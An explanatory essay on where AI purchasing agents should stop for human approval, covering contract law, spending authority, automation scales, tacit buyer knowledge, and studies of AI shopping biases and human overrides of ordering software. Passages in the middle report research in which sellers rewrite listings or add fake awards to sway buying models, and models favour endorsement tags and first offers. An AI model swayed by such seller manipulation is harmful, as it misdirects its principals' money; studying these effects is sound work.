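# Where AI agents should stop and defer to people in business purchasing

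## How a business purchase becomes binding, and what buyers know that records do not

Business purchasing, or procurement, is how a company gets the goods and services it runs on. Staff decide what they need, look for suppliers, agree on a price and terms, take delivery and pay. Companies have long used software to keep purchasing records and route forms between staff. An AI agent can do more because it uses an AI model to choose steps and carry them out with tools such as search, email or payment. A company can ask an agent to find a supplier and can also let it place the order.

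Placing an order carries very different risks from finding options. Software that gathers, compares and ranks options for a person to choose from provides decision support, which the person can ignore. Placing an order, accepting a quote or signing a contract is a commitment that binds the business to pay. An agent should stop and ask a person at some point between ranking the options and making the commitment. The right point depends partly on how the purchase works and partly on what people in the company know that the agent does not.

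### From request to payment

In an invented example, a factory is running low on seals for its pumps. The maintenance supervisor files a request for 500 of them with a delivery deadline, and a manager with a budget approves it. A buyer asks vendors for quotes, compares the replies and picks one. The buyer then sends a purchase order, a numbered document that sets out the goods, the price, the delivery date and the terms. The vendor acknowledges the order and ships the seals. Warehouse staff count what arrives, the vendor sends an invoice, and a clerk checks the invoice against the order and the delivery record before the company pays. BCG's *Procurement* (2026), a consultancy's slide deck on AI in purchasing, divides the work in much the same way, from defining the need to processing the invoice.

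A business normally becomes bound to a purchase around the time it sends the purchase order. If the vendor's quote was a firm offer, the order accepts it and forms a contract immediately. If the quote only indicated a price, the order is itself the offer, and the contract forms when the vendor accepts. Either way, once the order goes out, the buyer doesn't have to do anything more for the contract to form. Payment usually comes weeks later and settles a debt that already exists. If a company lets an agent send orders and has a person approve only the payments, that person reviews each purchase after the company has committed to it.

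In practice, buyers can often cancel an order on easier terms than contract law sets. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms; nearly all of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Under contract law, a buyer who orders 1,000 widgets at a dollar each must take all of them or pay the seller's expenses so far plus the lost profit. Yet all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about cancellation expected to be able to cancel freely, paying only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept this. One lawyer's clients objected when he called a cancelled order a breach of contract, because they saw nothing wrong with cancelling.

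The terms of the deal were just as loose. A purchase order might have two dozen paragraphs of small print on the back, and the seller's acknowledgment might have up to fifty, which often conflicted with the buyer's. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents said such conflicts were frequent, and that they treated the purchase as complete anyway unless a term was really objectionable. One maker of packaging audited its orders from a few days in each of four years and found that between 59.5% and 75% of them had produced no agreement on terms or no contract at all. The clerk who checked acknowledgments handled 100 to 500 forms a day and read only the fronts.

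This evidence is old and comes from one state, mostly from manufacturers. Macaulay warned of sampling bias, and American sales law has changed since. The evidence is still relevant to AI agents. An agent could read the back of every form, which no clerk could, but it would then have to identify which conflicts an experienced buyer lets pass. The freedom to cancel was a courtesy between people who expected to deal with each other again. An agent ordering from a vendor it has just found through a search can't rely on that courtesy, so it should treat the order as final.

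### Who may commit the money

Companies limit which employees can send purchase orders. A delegation of authority is a company's written rule on who may commit how much money, and for what. In the pump-seal factory, it might let the supervisor commit $1,000, the plant manager $25,000, and only the finance director anything above that. The limits are not based on expertise. A car-parts maker told Macaulay that its engineers had several times committed it to buying expensive machines. They had carefully specified how each machine was to be built but had forgotten to require that it produce any particular result.

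That rule needs a separate line for any agent that can send orders. TechTarget's *AI agents in enterprise software*, a trade publication's checklist for companies buying such systems, recommends asking which financial transactions an agent can execute without human review and what transaction values need approval first. A limit per order is a weak control by itself, because software can place ten $900 orders under a $1,000 limit as easily as one. A limit on total spending per month or per vendor closes most of that gap. These limits are internal rules, and the law of agency determines whether an order that exceeds them still binds the company.

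The other standard control is separation of duties, which prevents any one person or system from requesting, approving and paying for the same purchase. Amazon Business' *Autonomous procurement* (2026) lists it among the safeguards for AI purchasing, under the name segregation of duties. Without this rule, somebody who controls all the steps can invent a vendor, order from it and pay it. An honest mistake is also more likely to get through when nobody else checks the purchase.

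Agents make this rule harder to follow because their appeal is that they can run the whole process. A company could formally satisfy the rule by assigning the steps to separate agents, but that may not give much protection. If all the agents run on the same AI model and consult the same vendor file, a false entry in the file can cause the same error in each of them, so the second approval adds little to the first.

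### The commitment ladder

There are several arrangements between advising and buying, and engineers described them long before anyone applied AI to purchasing. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people direct remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, introduced a scale of ten levels of automation. At level one, the person does everything. At levels two to four, the computer offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level five, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six, it acts unless the person vetoes in time. At level seven, it acts and then reports to the person; at level eight, it reports only if asked, and at level nine, only if it decides to. At level ten, it acts without regard to the person.

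Applied to purchasing, the scale becomes a commitment ladder, the steps from recommending an option, through preparing an order, to buying without asking:

| What the software does | What the person does | Level on the 1978 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lists or ranks vendors | Chooses and orders | 2 to 4 |
| Prepares the order | Approves it before it goes out | 5 |
| Announces the order, then sends it after a set time | Can veto within that time | 6 |
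| Buys within limits and reports | Reads the report afterwards | 7 |
| Buys and reports only on request, or never | May first learn of it from the invoice | 8 to 10 |

The important difference is between an agent that prepares an order and waits for approval and one that sends the order after a delay unless the manager objects. If the manager is on holiday, only the second commits the company to a purchase. Amazon Business recommends increasing autonomy gradually, from read-only insights to recommendations, then execution with approval, then execution within limits. Its sequence has no veto stage.

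A system's position on the ladder has little to do with how sophisticated its software is. A stock system with no AI commits money without asking anyone when it follows a fixed rule such as "when fewer than 100 seals remain, order 500", while an advanced agent that interviews vendors by email and writes a ten-page comparison may commit no money.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed another limitation of the single scale in 2000 by splitting automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The factory might let an agent collect every quote and work out every delivered price unsupervised, have it suggest a vendor, and require a person to send the order. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the original levels, and the four functions are the better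 guide to designing a system. The single scale remains useful for deciding how much authority an agent should have, because commitment occurs almost entirely in the last function.

Undersea work differs from purchasing in whether a person can take over partway through a task. The operator of an experimental manipulator arm developed at the same MIT laboratory could do so by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick. A purchase order has no intermediate stage at which the buyer can step in, and once the vendor has accepted it, the buyer can regain control only by asking the vendor.

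### What buyers know and have not written down

If an agent knew everything the supervisor and the buyer know, it would have less reason to stop and ask them. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which experienced people use but have not written down and often cannot fully state. An agent may therefore face several different obstacles to getting this knowledge, and they call for different remedies.

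The simplest reason is that nobody recorded the fact. The supervisor remembers that a vendor's last few deliveries came late, while the purchasing system holds only the orders and invoices. Salesmen and purchasing agents in Macaulay's interviews exchanged a great deal of unrecorded information. They had often dealt with each other for between five and 25 years, and they traded gossip about shortages, price rises and firms that had let customers down. All of this could have been recorded, and some industrial buyers in the study already graded each supplier's performance on "report cards" that they sent to the supplier's top management. Better data can remove most of this obstacle fairly easily. Columns for the promised and actual delivery dates would record what the supervisor remembers and show where memory has exaggerated one bad week.

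Other facts hold only for one site or one relationship. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that an economy depends largely on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing about a half-empty ship or surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Arguing against central economic planning, he reasoned that planners work from statistics, which lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details, any of which may decide a particular case. He concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

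With good data, a company's software can keep a separate delivery record for each vendor at each plant, which partly meets Hayek's objection that a planning board must work from averages. But circumstances change faster than people update records. The spare pump that made a late delivery harmless in March may be in use by June. Records this detailed may also cover few deliveries. If two of a vendor's ten deliveries to a plant were late, the observed rate is 20%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Pooling records from all the company's plants would narrow the interval but bring back the averaging that Hayek criticized.

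Hayek thought that, besides local knowledge, the man on the spot needs to know how conditions elsewhere affect him, and that he learns this from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise without learning why. An agent that compares prices across hundreds of vendors uses this mechanism better than any human buyer could. But a quoted price reflects only part of what matters to a particular plant, as the example of the seals will show.

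Knowledge of relationships is local in the same way. Macaulay found that buyers built up goodwill with suppliers in case goods ran short, and that unusually demanding buyers became known for it and got no more than they could force out of the suppliers still willing to deal with them. Sometimes a supplier was also a customer, which limited how hard anyone could push it. A database can record that a supplier is also a customer, but how much goodwill is left after a hard negotiation would be hard to record.

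The hardest obstacle is judgment that people cannot put into rules. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started with skills. A cyclist can balance without being able to say how, and can ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong theory of balance. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscular acts, and turning full attention to those acts disrupts the riding. He extended the idea to recognition. A doctor learns to identify a disease at the bedside, under a teacher, because the textbook list of symptoms is useless without practice in applying it. In a laboratory example he took from psychologists, people who received electric shocks after certain nonsense syllables came to anticipate the shocks, but named the wrong syllables when asked. Polanyi's best-known statement of the idea, in *The Tacit Dimension*,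 is that "we can know more than we can tell."

A buyer who says that a vendor "sounded wrong on the phone" is in the same position as the doctor, though he did not write about purchasing. The buyer's judgment may be good even if the reasons given for it are bad. Turning buyers' interview answers into rules will therefore lose some of what they know, and may write errors into the system. Polanyi accepted that analysis can recover part of a skill, as motion studies do in training, but he claimed that someone with the knack still has to put the listed parts together.

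Modern AI models, however, do not need the rules. They learn from examples, as the medical student does, and could pick up a pattern in vendors' emails that no buyer could state. I think this refutes the strict claim that a machine can never acquire such judgment. But the models need examples with known outcomes, and most companies have not recorded the phone calls or noted which suspicions proved right.

 

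### The pump seals, worked through

In the invented case, Vendor A quotes $9,000 for the 500 seals, and its terms add $640 for freight and a $150 small-order fee. Vendor B quotes $9,750 delivered. The supervisor knows that A delivers late 20% of the time and B 5%, and that a late delivery costs the plant $6,000 in lost production. The full cost is the listed price plus freight, fees, taxes and the expected cost of late or faulty delivery, but this example omits taxes and faults for simplicity.

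| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price | $9,000 | $9,750 |
| Freight and fees | $790 | $0 |
| Delivered price | $9,790 | $9,750 |
| Expected cost of lateness | 20% × $6,000 = $1,200 | 5% × $6,000 = $300 |
| Full cost | $10,990 | $10,050 |

A's listed price is $750 lower, but B is $40 cheaper once freight and the fee are included. Software that reads the terms can work this out without the supervisor. Adding the cost of lateness makes B $940 cheaper, which doesn't change the choice.

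The supervisor's knowledge would change the decision if vendor A waived its small-order fee. A's delivered price would drop to $9,640, which is $110 below B's, and an agent working from the documents alone would buy from A. But B's late rate is 15 percentage points lower, so B is still the better choice if a late delivery costs more than $110 ÷ 0.15, or about $733. The agent only needs to know whether a late delivery would cost more than that, not the supervisor's exact figure of $6,000. The supervisor can answer in a few seconds, and the agent can calculate whether the answer is worth the interruption.

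The late rates belong in a delivery log. The $6,000 is harder to record, because it depends on whether this plant has a spare pump this month. If the supervisor adds that A's new sales manager seems likely to fix the problems, there is no column for that. Researchers have measured the value of staff knowledge in shops where employees can overrule the ordering software.

### How far businesses let agents buy in 2026

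Most of the available figures measure the use of AI somewhere in purchasing, which is much broader than letting an agent commit money. In April, PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement* (2026) reported research by the outlet's own data arm on US firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. A quarter of them were using generative AI in the cycle from order to payment, and another 48% were considering it. The article does not give the number of firms surveyed. In July, BCG judged that most organisations were still concentrating on copilots, which are assistants that help a person with a task, and on isolated automation. BCG is a consultancy that sells advice on moving beyond these tools.

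Software vendors have paid for some of the larger surveys. In January and February 2026, the research firm Foundry questioned procurement staff at companies with revenue above $500 million ($750 million in North America); 63% of the respondents were primary decision-makers. Zycus, a vendor of purchasing software, summarised the result as most organisations having automation and almost none having autonomy. Zycus' *Agentic AI in Procurement* (2026), based on a survey of 261 procurement leaders that it commissioned from the analysts Forrester, describes agentic AI as real and deployed. The two descriptions can both be true if "deployed" includes agents that draft and route documents for a person to approve, but a vendor has reasons to stress both the lack of autonomy and the progress of adoption.

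Far more organisations plan to use agentic AI than use it now. The analyst firm Ardent Partners reports, in a paper distributed by the vendor ORO Labs, that between 67% and 84% of organisations plan to deploy it within two to three years. Ramp, which sells spending software, said in a press release carried by PYMNTS that its procurement customers cut vendor costs by an average of 16% a year, but the figure has no comparison group. Respondents to a 2026 BCG survey most often reported gains in speed and less manual work, and BCG expects better deals with suppliers to take longer to appear.

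## What a product ranking already decides before anyone buys

Even when software only ranks vendors and a person places the order, the ranking can settle part of the decision before that person starts reading. A busy buyer reads the top few entries, with whatever prices and claims the software found. If something irrelevant, such as a product's place on a web page, helped put those entries at the top, it has influenced which products the buyer considers.

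### What moves a model's choice

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to test what AI models respond to when they shop. Its page showed eight products of one type in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings for goods from toothpaste to washing machines. A model received a screenshot and an instruction to pick a good product for a typical person, then put one in the cart. Picking one product out of eight is the same task as choosing the top item in a ranking, so the results are relevant to software that only recommends.

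For each of eight product types, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, altered prices, ratings and review counts, and attached tags at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) and a low-stock warning. This made good products no more likely than bad ones to carry a tag, so if tagged products sold better, the tag was the cause.

The researchers then fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score U, the sum of contributions from its position, tags, price, rating and reviews. The chance of picking product j is exp(U_j) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all eight products. When Claude Sonnet 4 was choosing, the "Overall Pick" tag added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being picked by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the tag raises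 its odds to 2.9 to 9, a chance of about 24%.

The table shows what happens to a product that starts with a 10% chance. The last row is a calculation from the published coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
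| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

The shop's endorsement tag increased a product's sales far more than a 10% discount did. A seller who gained the tag could raise the price by an estimated 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and still sell as much. Both figures are probably extrapolated beyond the price changes tested in the experiment, but the tag's effect is large either way.

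Position also mattered, though differently for each model. If all eight products were identical, each place on the page should win 12.5% of the time. By the fitted coefficients, the top left corner would win about 37% of the time with GPT-4.1. With Claude Sonnet 4, the best place is second from the left in the top row, at about 27%, while the bottom right corner gets 4.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder preference for the top row and favoured the right side. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the effect, which persisted when a plain text list replaced the page. Telling them to ignore position and prioritise price made price count for more and the endorsement for less, but some of the position effect remained.

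To offset the effect of list order, a company could shuffle the options, run the comparison many times and count how often each vendor wins. Subtracting a fixed bonus for being listed first would take less computation, but *Fragile Preferences* (2025), a study of models comparing résumés and colours, suggests that this would fail. The models favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when the options were weaker.

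The models also made simpler errors. When one of eight otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it 9% of the time, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed 64% of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it in 29% of trials, compared with only 7% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. When a comparison depends on one number, ordinary software should do the sorting because it doesn't make these errors.

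Sellers can exploit these habits. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI model one product's listing and its competitors' sales, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. The rewrites raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three-quarters of them made no significant difference, but one added 22 points to a mousepad's share with GPT-4.1.

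The choice of model also changes which products sell. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, against about 25% for the other two models, and some stapler brands sold nothing. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. A company that tests its ranking software once can't assume the results still hold after an update.

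Newer models have since replaced all three. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, names GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and reports effects in the same directions, but doesn't give their sizes. The figures above are therefore a poor guide to how strong the biases are in late 2026. They also come from a deliberately vague request. When given a budget or a brand, the three main models almost always complied, though Claude Sonnet 4 failed 4% of the time when asked for a colour. A factory that specifies the exact part it needs leaves less room for such biases, but they can still determine which vendor an agent chooses when several meet the specification.

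### Vendors the agent never contacts

The mock shop showed the model all eight products. In most purchases, the agent has to find the vendors first, and it may miss the best one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customer agents shopped among 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish from a place with outdoor seating and live music. Each customer's agent searched, exchanged messages with businesses, received offers and paid for one.

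The researchers scored each purchase by what it was worth to the customer minus the price. A purchase that missed any requirement was worth nothing, so the customer lost whatever they paid. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. The agents did worse when they had to search by keyword.

Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 lowered the customers' total benefit even further, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they saw. They also tended to buy from whoever answered first, choosing the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never.

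Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents that take the first offer often miss a better one, because a longer list leads them to write to more businesses that fit poorly, and some of those reply early. In business purchasing, this habit would favour a vendor with an automatic quoting system over one who takes a day to check the drawings. Buyers who invite sealed bids avoid this problem by setting a deadline and comparing nothing until it passes, and an agent can do the same.

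The market was artificial and the models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular product on sale today. The researchers recommend that people keep control of high-stakes purchases. That helps only if the person knows about vendors the agent left off its shortlist.

In software development, an AI agent can choose a product without anyone noticing that a choice was made. The site Amplifying gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open-ended prompts that named no products. When a developer asks such an agent to "add a database" and lets it proceed, it picks a product, installs it and writes code that depends on it. Even if the product is free at first, the company may later pay for it without anyone having compared the alternatives.

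### Prices that grow at checkout

A ranking by price can mislead because the listed price is often incomplete. Conor Plunkett, who works on payment systems for AI agents, gives several examples in Manifund's *delegated ai payment safety benchmark*, a funding proposal for a test called PayBench. In one, a user asks for a replacement charger under $50, and shipping brings the total to $53.98. In another, the cheapest tool for exporting a PDF is a $1 trial that turns into a subscription at $39 a month. If the trial lasts a month and nobody cancels, the first year costs $1 + 11 × $39 = $430. The right price to rank the tool by depends on whether somebody will remember to cancel, which a listing can't show.

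The effect of a small-order charge depends on how much the business buys. Suppose vendor C lists gloves at $9 a box but adds $30 to orders under $200, while vendor D charges $11 a box with no extras. Ten boxes cost $120 from C and $110 from D. Twenty boxes cost $210 from C and $220 from D. C is cheaper only when the business buys more than 15 boxes, but a ranking by listed price always puts it first.

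As with the pump seals, fees like these can reverse the order of two vendors. They also give vendors an incentive to shift charges out of the listed price, because moving $5 to shipping raises a vendor's ranking while the buyer pays the same total. An agent can often find the real total by filling a cart, entering the delivery address and stopping before payment. If a vendor quotes freight only on request, the agent has to get a quote before it can know the total.

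PayBench would test how agents handle such cases. Plunkett plans 25 pairs of scenarios, with one detail in each pair changed so that buying is right in one scenario and wrong in the other. Because an agent could avoid every wrong purchase by refusing to buy anything, he would report both how often agents go ahead when they should stop and how often they stop when they should go ahead. He hypothesizes that agents will often complete the obvious task while breaking a less obvious limit. The project page reports no results, so his examples show how a price comparison can go wrong but not how often it does.

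### Accepting the top suggestion

Buyers would catch many of these errors if they checked every ranking carefully, but people often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, even when evidence against it is at hand. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

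Experience only partly helped the radiologists resist bad suggestions, even though the scan in front of them held all the evidence they needed to disagree. A buyer reading a ranking sees neither the fee the software missed nor the vendor it left out, so experience would probably help less. Buying gloves is a different task from grading scans, though, and a buyer who knows a vendor well may resist a bad suggestion more easily.

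### Buyers have favourites too

People may be no better than agents at looking past a ranking. Human shoppers also favour whatever is at the top of the page, and many buyers call the same familiar vendors every time. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) gives this view some support. It compared 7,000 shopping sessions by AI agents with field data on people. The agents searched more extensively, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of inspection less for them than for people. But the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a pattern not found in the human data.

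By contrast, researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested 17 models in more than 80,000 shopping experiments and found that the models were far more sensitive than people to order, ratings, prices and nudges. Both findings can be true, since the earlier finding concerns which listings a shopper looks at and this one concerns which product the shopper picks. An agent may read more of the list than a person would and still give too much weight to an endorsement or a slightly higher rating.

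A buyer's loyalty to a familiar brand may be based on years of on-time deliveries. A shop's "Overall Pick" tag reflects the shop's criteria, which may have nothing to do with what the buyer's plant needs. If 50 buyers favour different vendors, their mistakes partly cancel out across the market, but 50 companies using the same model may all overlook the same vendor at once.

The reply is a good reason to use ranking software, especially when the buyer would otherwise have no time to look beyond three vendors, but it doesn't show that the buyer makes the decision. A buyer who replaces their own habitual choice with a model's habitual choice still hasn't compared the vendors.

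### What the buyer needs to see

For the buyer to have a real choice, the ranking has to include some of what the software would otherwise leave out. For the order of ten boxes of gloves, with two more invented vendors, it might look like this:

| Vendor | Cost of 10 boxes | Reliability claim | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | $110 delivered | 9 of the last 10 orders on time | The company's own delivery log |
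| C | $120, including $30 small-order fee | "Ships same day" | The vendor's website |
| E | $95 plus freight, not yet quoted | 4.7 stars | Reviews on a marketplace |
| F (excluded) | Not checked | None found | Not on the approved vendor list |

The entry for E matters most, because software that treats a missing fee as zero would rank E first at $95. If the software marks the freight fee as unknown instead, the buyer knows to ask for it. The buyer can then easily check whether freight is less than $15, which would make E the cheapest.

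Listing the excluded vendors lets the buyer notice that F supplied the plant for years and dropped off the approved list because of a lapsed form. When a search finds hundreds of vendors, the software can group the excluded ones by reason and name only those that failed on a single point. It should also report how many vendors it found but never contacted, since the agents in the Microsoft market would have left most businesses in that group.

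The source of a claim matters because vendors write many of the claims about their own products. Bansal and colleagues added fake awards and invented popularity to some businesses' descriptions. Payments to those businesses rose when smaller open models such as GPT-OSS-20B did the buying, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. A buyer who can see that "award-winning" comes from the vendor's own website can discount it, whichever model produced the ranking.

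More detail won't eliminate automation bias, and a buyer may skip a long table as easily as a short one. The software can help by starting with the fact most likely to change the buyer's choice, in this case E's missing freight charge. For a $110 order of gloves, checking anything beyond that may not be worth the buyer's time.

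## Retail ordering systems that staff can overrule

Shops have used ordering software for decades. Much of it counts the stock, predicts sales and proposes an order, which staff can accept or change. On the commitment ladder, this is the step where software prepares an order and a person approves it. Company records can show both the proposed order and the one the shop placed, so researchers can check whether the changes helped. The same question matters for AI agents, because human approval is a useful check on the quality of their orders only if people's changes tend to improve them.

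### Store managers who moved orders to quieter days

Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied a supermarket chain whose store managers could change the software's proposals. They combined records of orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item-store pairs across five stores. The managers consistently changed the proposals by bringing orders forward from busy days to quieter ones.

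The software was meant to minimise costs, but it left out the cost of handling goods in the store. Suppose a $60 case of coffee arrives on Wednesday instead of Saturday. At a holding cost of 25% a year, three extra days in stock cost about 12 cents. If shelving the case takes $1.00 of staff time on a Saturday and $0.60 on a Wednesday, the early delivery saves 40 cents in labour and leaves the shop 28 cents better off. Software that counts only the 12 cents will always propose Saturday. The software also left out the extra sales a shop can make by keeping its shelves better stocked.

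In the study, product features such as shelf space, case size relative to daily demand, and uncertainty in that demand explained much of how managers moved orders. This suggests that the managers were responding to real costs rather than simply trying to make their own week easier, although records of what they did can't fully show why they did it.

The researchers then built a rule that adjusted the software's proposals as managers typically did. They drew on management coefficients theory, which Edward Bowman proposed in 1963. Bowman argued that experienced managers make good decisions on average but apply their judgment erratically, so a formula fitted to their past decisions can do better than they do. The new rule outperformed the managers by spreading the handling work more evenly while keeping a similar amount of stock, though the published summary gives no figure for profit.

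The ordering rule could use the managers' knowledge without anyone having to put it into words, which is encouraging for anyone trying to recover tacit knowledge from records. Once the rule includes handling costs, managers should no longer move orders out of habit, because that would correct for the same costs twice.

### Merchants who kept slow-selling car parts

The supermarket managers were correcting an error that the software made every week. Kesavan and Kushwaha tested more varied overrides in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020). A retailer of replacement car parts had a tool that flagged products for removal from particular stores. The retailer's merchants, who decide what its stores carry, could overrule the tool and keep a product on the shelf.

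The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. For each product, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores where the tool had flagged that product and followed the merchant in the other 85%. It then compared profits after subtracting the cost of holding stock. Without random assignment, the comparison would have been misleading, because the products on which merchants overrule the tool differ from the ones they leave alone.

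Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profit on products whose sales were still growing but reduced it on mature and declining ones. In supplementary regressions, the gain on a growing product was roughly three times the loss on an older one. The losses still outweighed the gains because few of the products were growing (only about a tenth of the cases, as inferred from the coefficients).

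A likely explanation is that sales records for a new part are short and understate future demand. A merchant may know, for example, that a popular car model is about to reach the age when its brakes wear out. For a part that has sold for ten years, the records already contain most of what the merchant knows, and the merchant's reluctance to drop familiar products can do more harm than the extra knowledge does good.

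On these figures, the retailer would have earned more by letting merchants overrule the tool only on products with growing sales than by always following the tool or always following the merchants. The evidence comes from one company and one kind of decision, in which merchants could err only by keeping too much stock. Staff who can also cut an order may make different mistakes.

### Averaging with the algorithm

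The merchants applied their judgment to products where it added nothing. People make a related mistake when they combine their own forecast with a machine's. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, describes an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. The researchers expected participants to take a weighted average of the two forecasts, using the same weights for every product, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers call this naive advice weighting.

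An invented example shows the problem. A shop manager gives both forecasts equal weight, so w is 0.5:

| Product | What the manager knows | Algorithm's forecast | Manager's forecast | Average | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | A street festival that is missing from the data | 100 | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| Bread | Nothing extra | 100 | 140 | 120 | 100 |

The manager gives the algorithm the same weight for both products, which is too much for ice and too little for bread. Choosing another constant weight can't fix both, because any change that improves the ice forecast makes the bread forecast worse. The experiment confirmed this habit of constant weighting, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

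Participants' prediction error fell by 25% when they learned which inputs the algorithm used, even though its inner workings stayed hidden. In a further experiment, the researchers reduced error by 34% by steering people away from averaging and having them use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm.

A company can get a similar effect by asking a different question. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The manager would answer "100 more" for ice and "no change" for bread. The paper proves, using simplified models, that this produces more accurate predictions when people make random errors. This is because the manager's full forecast includes errors about ordinary weekly demand, which the algorithm already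 estimates well, while the adjustment includes only errors about the festival. The method wouldn't correct a manager who always exaggerates the effect of festivals.

People can also count the same information twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information and combines it imperfectly with an AI recommendation. The effect of the recommendation depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. Suppose an agent adds 50 boxes to an order because a supplier has given notice of a coming shortage. If a buyer reads the same notice and adds another 50, the company has prepared for one shortage twice.

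### When people and AI do better together

Researchers have found similar losses outside retail. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the better of people or AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a manager does with a proposed order.

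The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for two of its tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
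| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This fits the car-parts experiment, where merchants improved results for the products they could assess better than the tool could and worsened them for the rest.

Comparison with the better of the two is a demanding test because a company must choose in advance between relying on the person and relying on the software, while the researchers could see afterwards which had scored higher. Picking the higher of two noisy scores also slightly inflates the benchmark. The average loss may therefore overstate what a company gives up by keeping a person involved.

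The problem persists with more recent AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read new experiments, this time only on generative AI. Their October update covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes.

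Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling separate subtasks. This finding is exploratory, and the 2024 analysis had too few such experiments to confirm it, but it fits the forecasting research. In purchasing, the agent could calculate the order and the manager could supply the facts it lacks, instead of each producing a complete order and then compromising between the two.

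People may also need to see how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with gains when participants also received feedback on outcomes, and with losses when they did not. Shops can give staff this feedback from sales records, but while a manager who orders too much can count the leftover stock, one who orders too little has to guess how many customers left without buying.

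### AI agents that draft supermarket orders

By 2026, developers were using AI agents for the same job. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-agent system built as a proof of concept with a large supermarket chain. One agent forecasts demand, another monitors stock, and a third drafts purchase orders for a supply chain manager to review.

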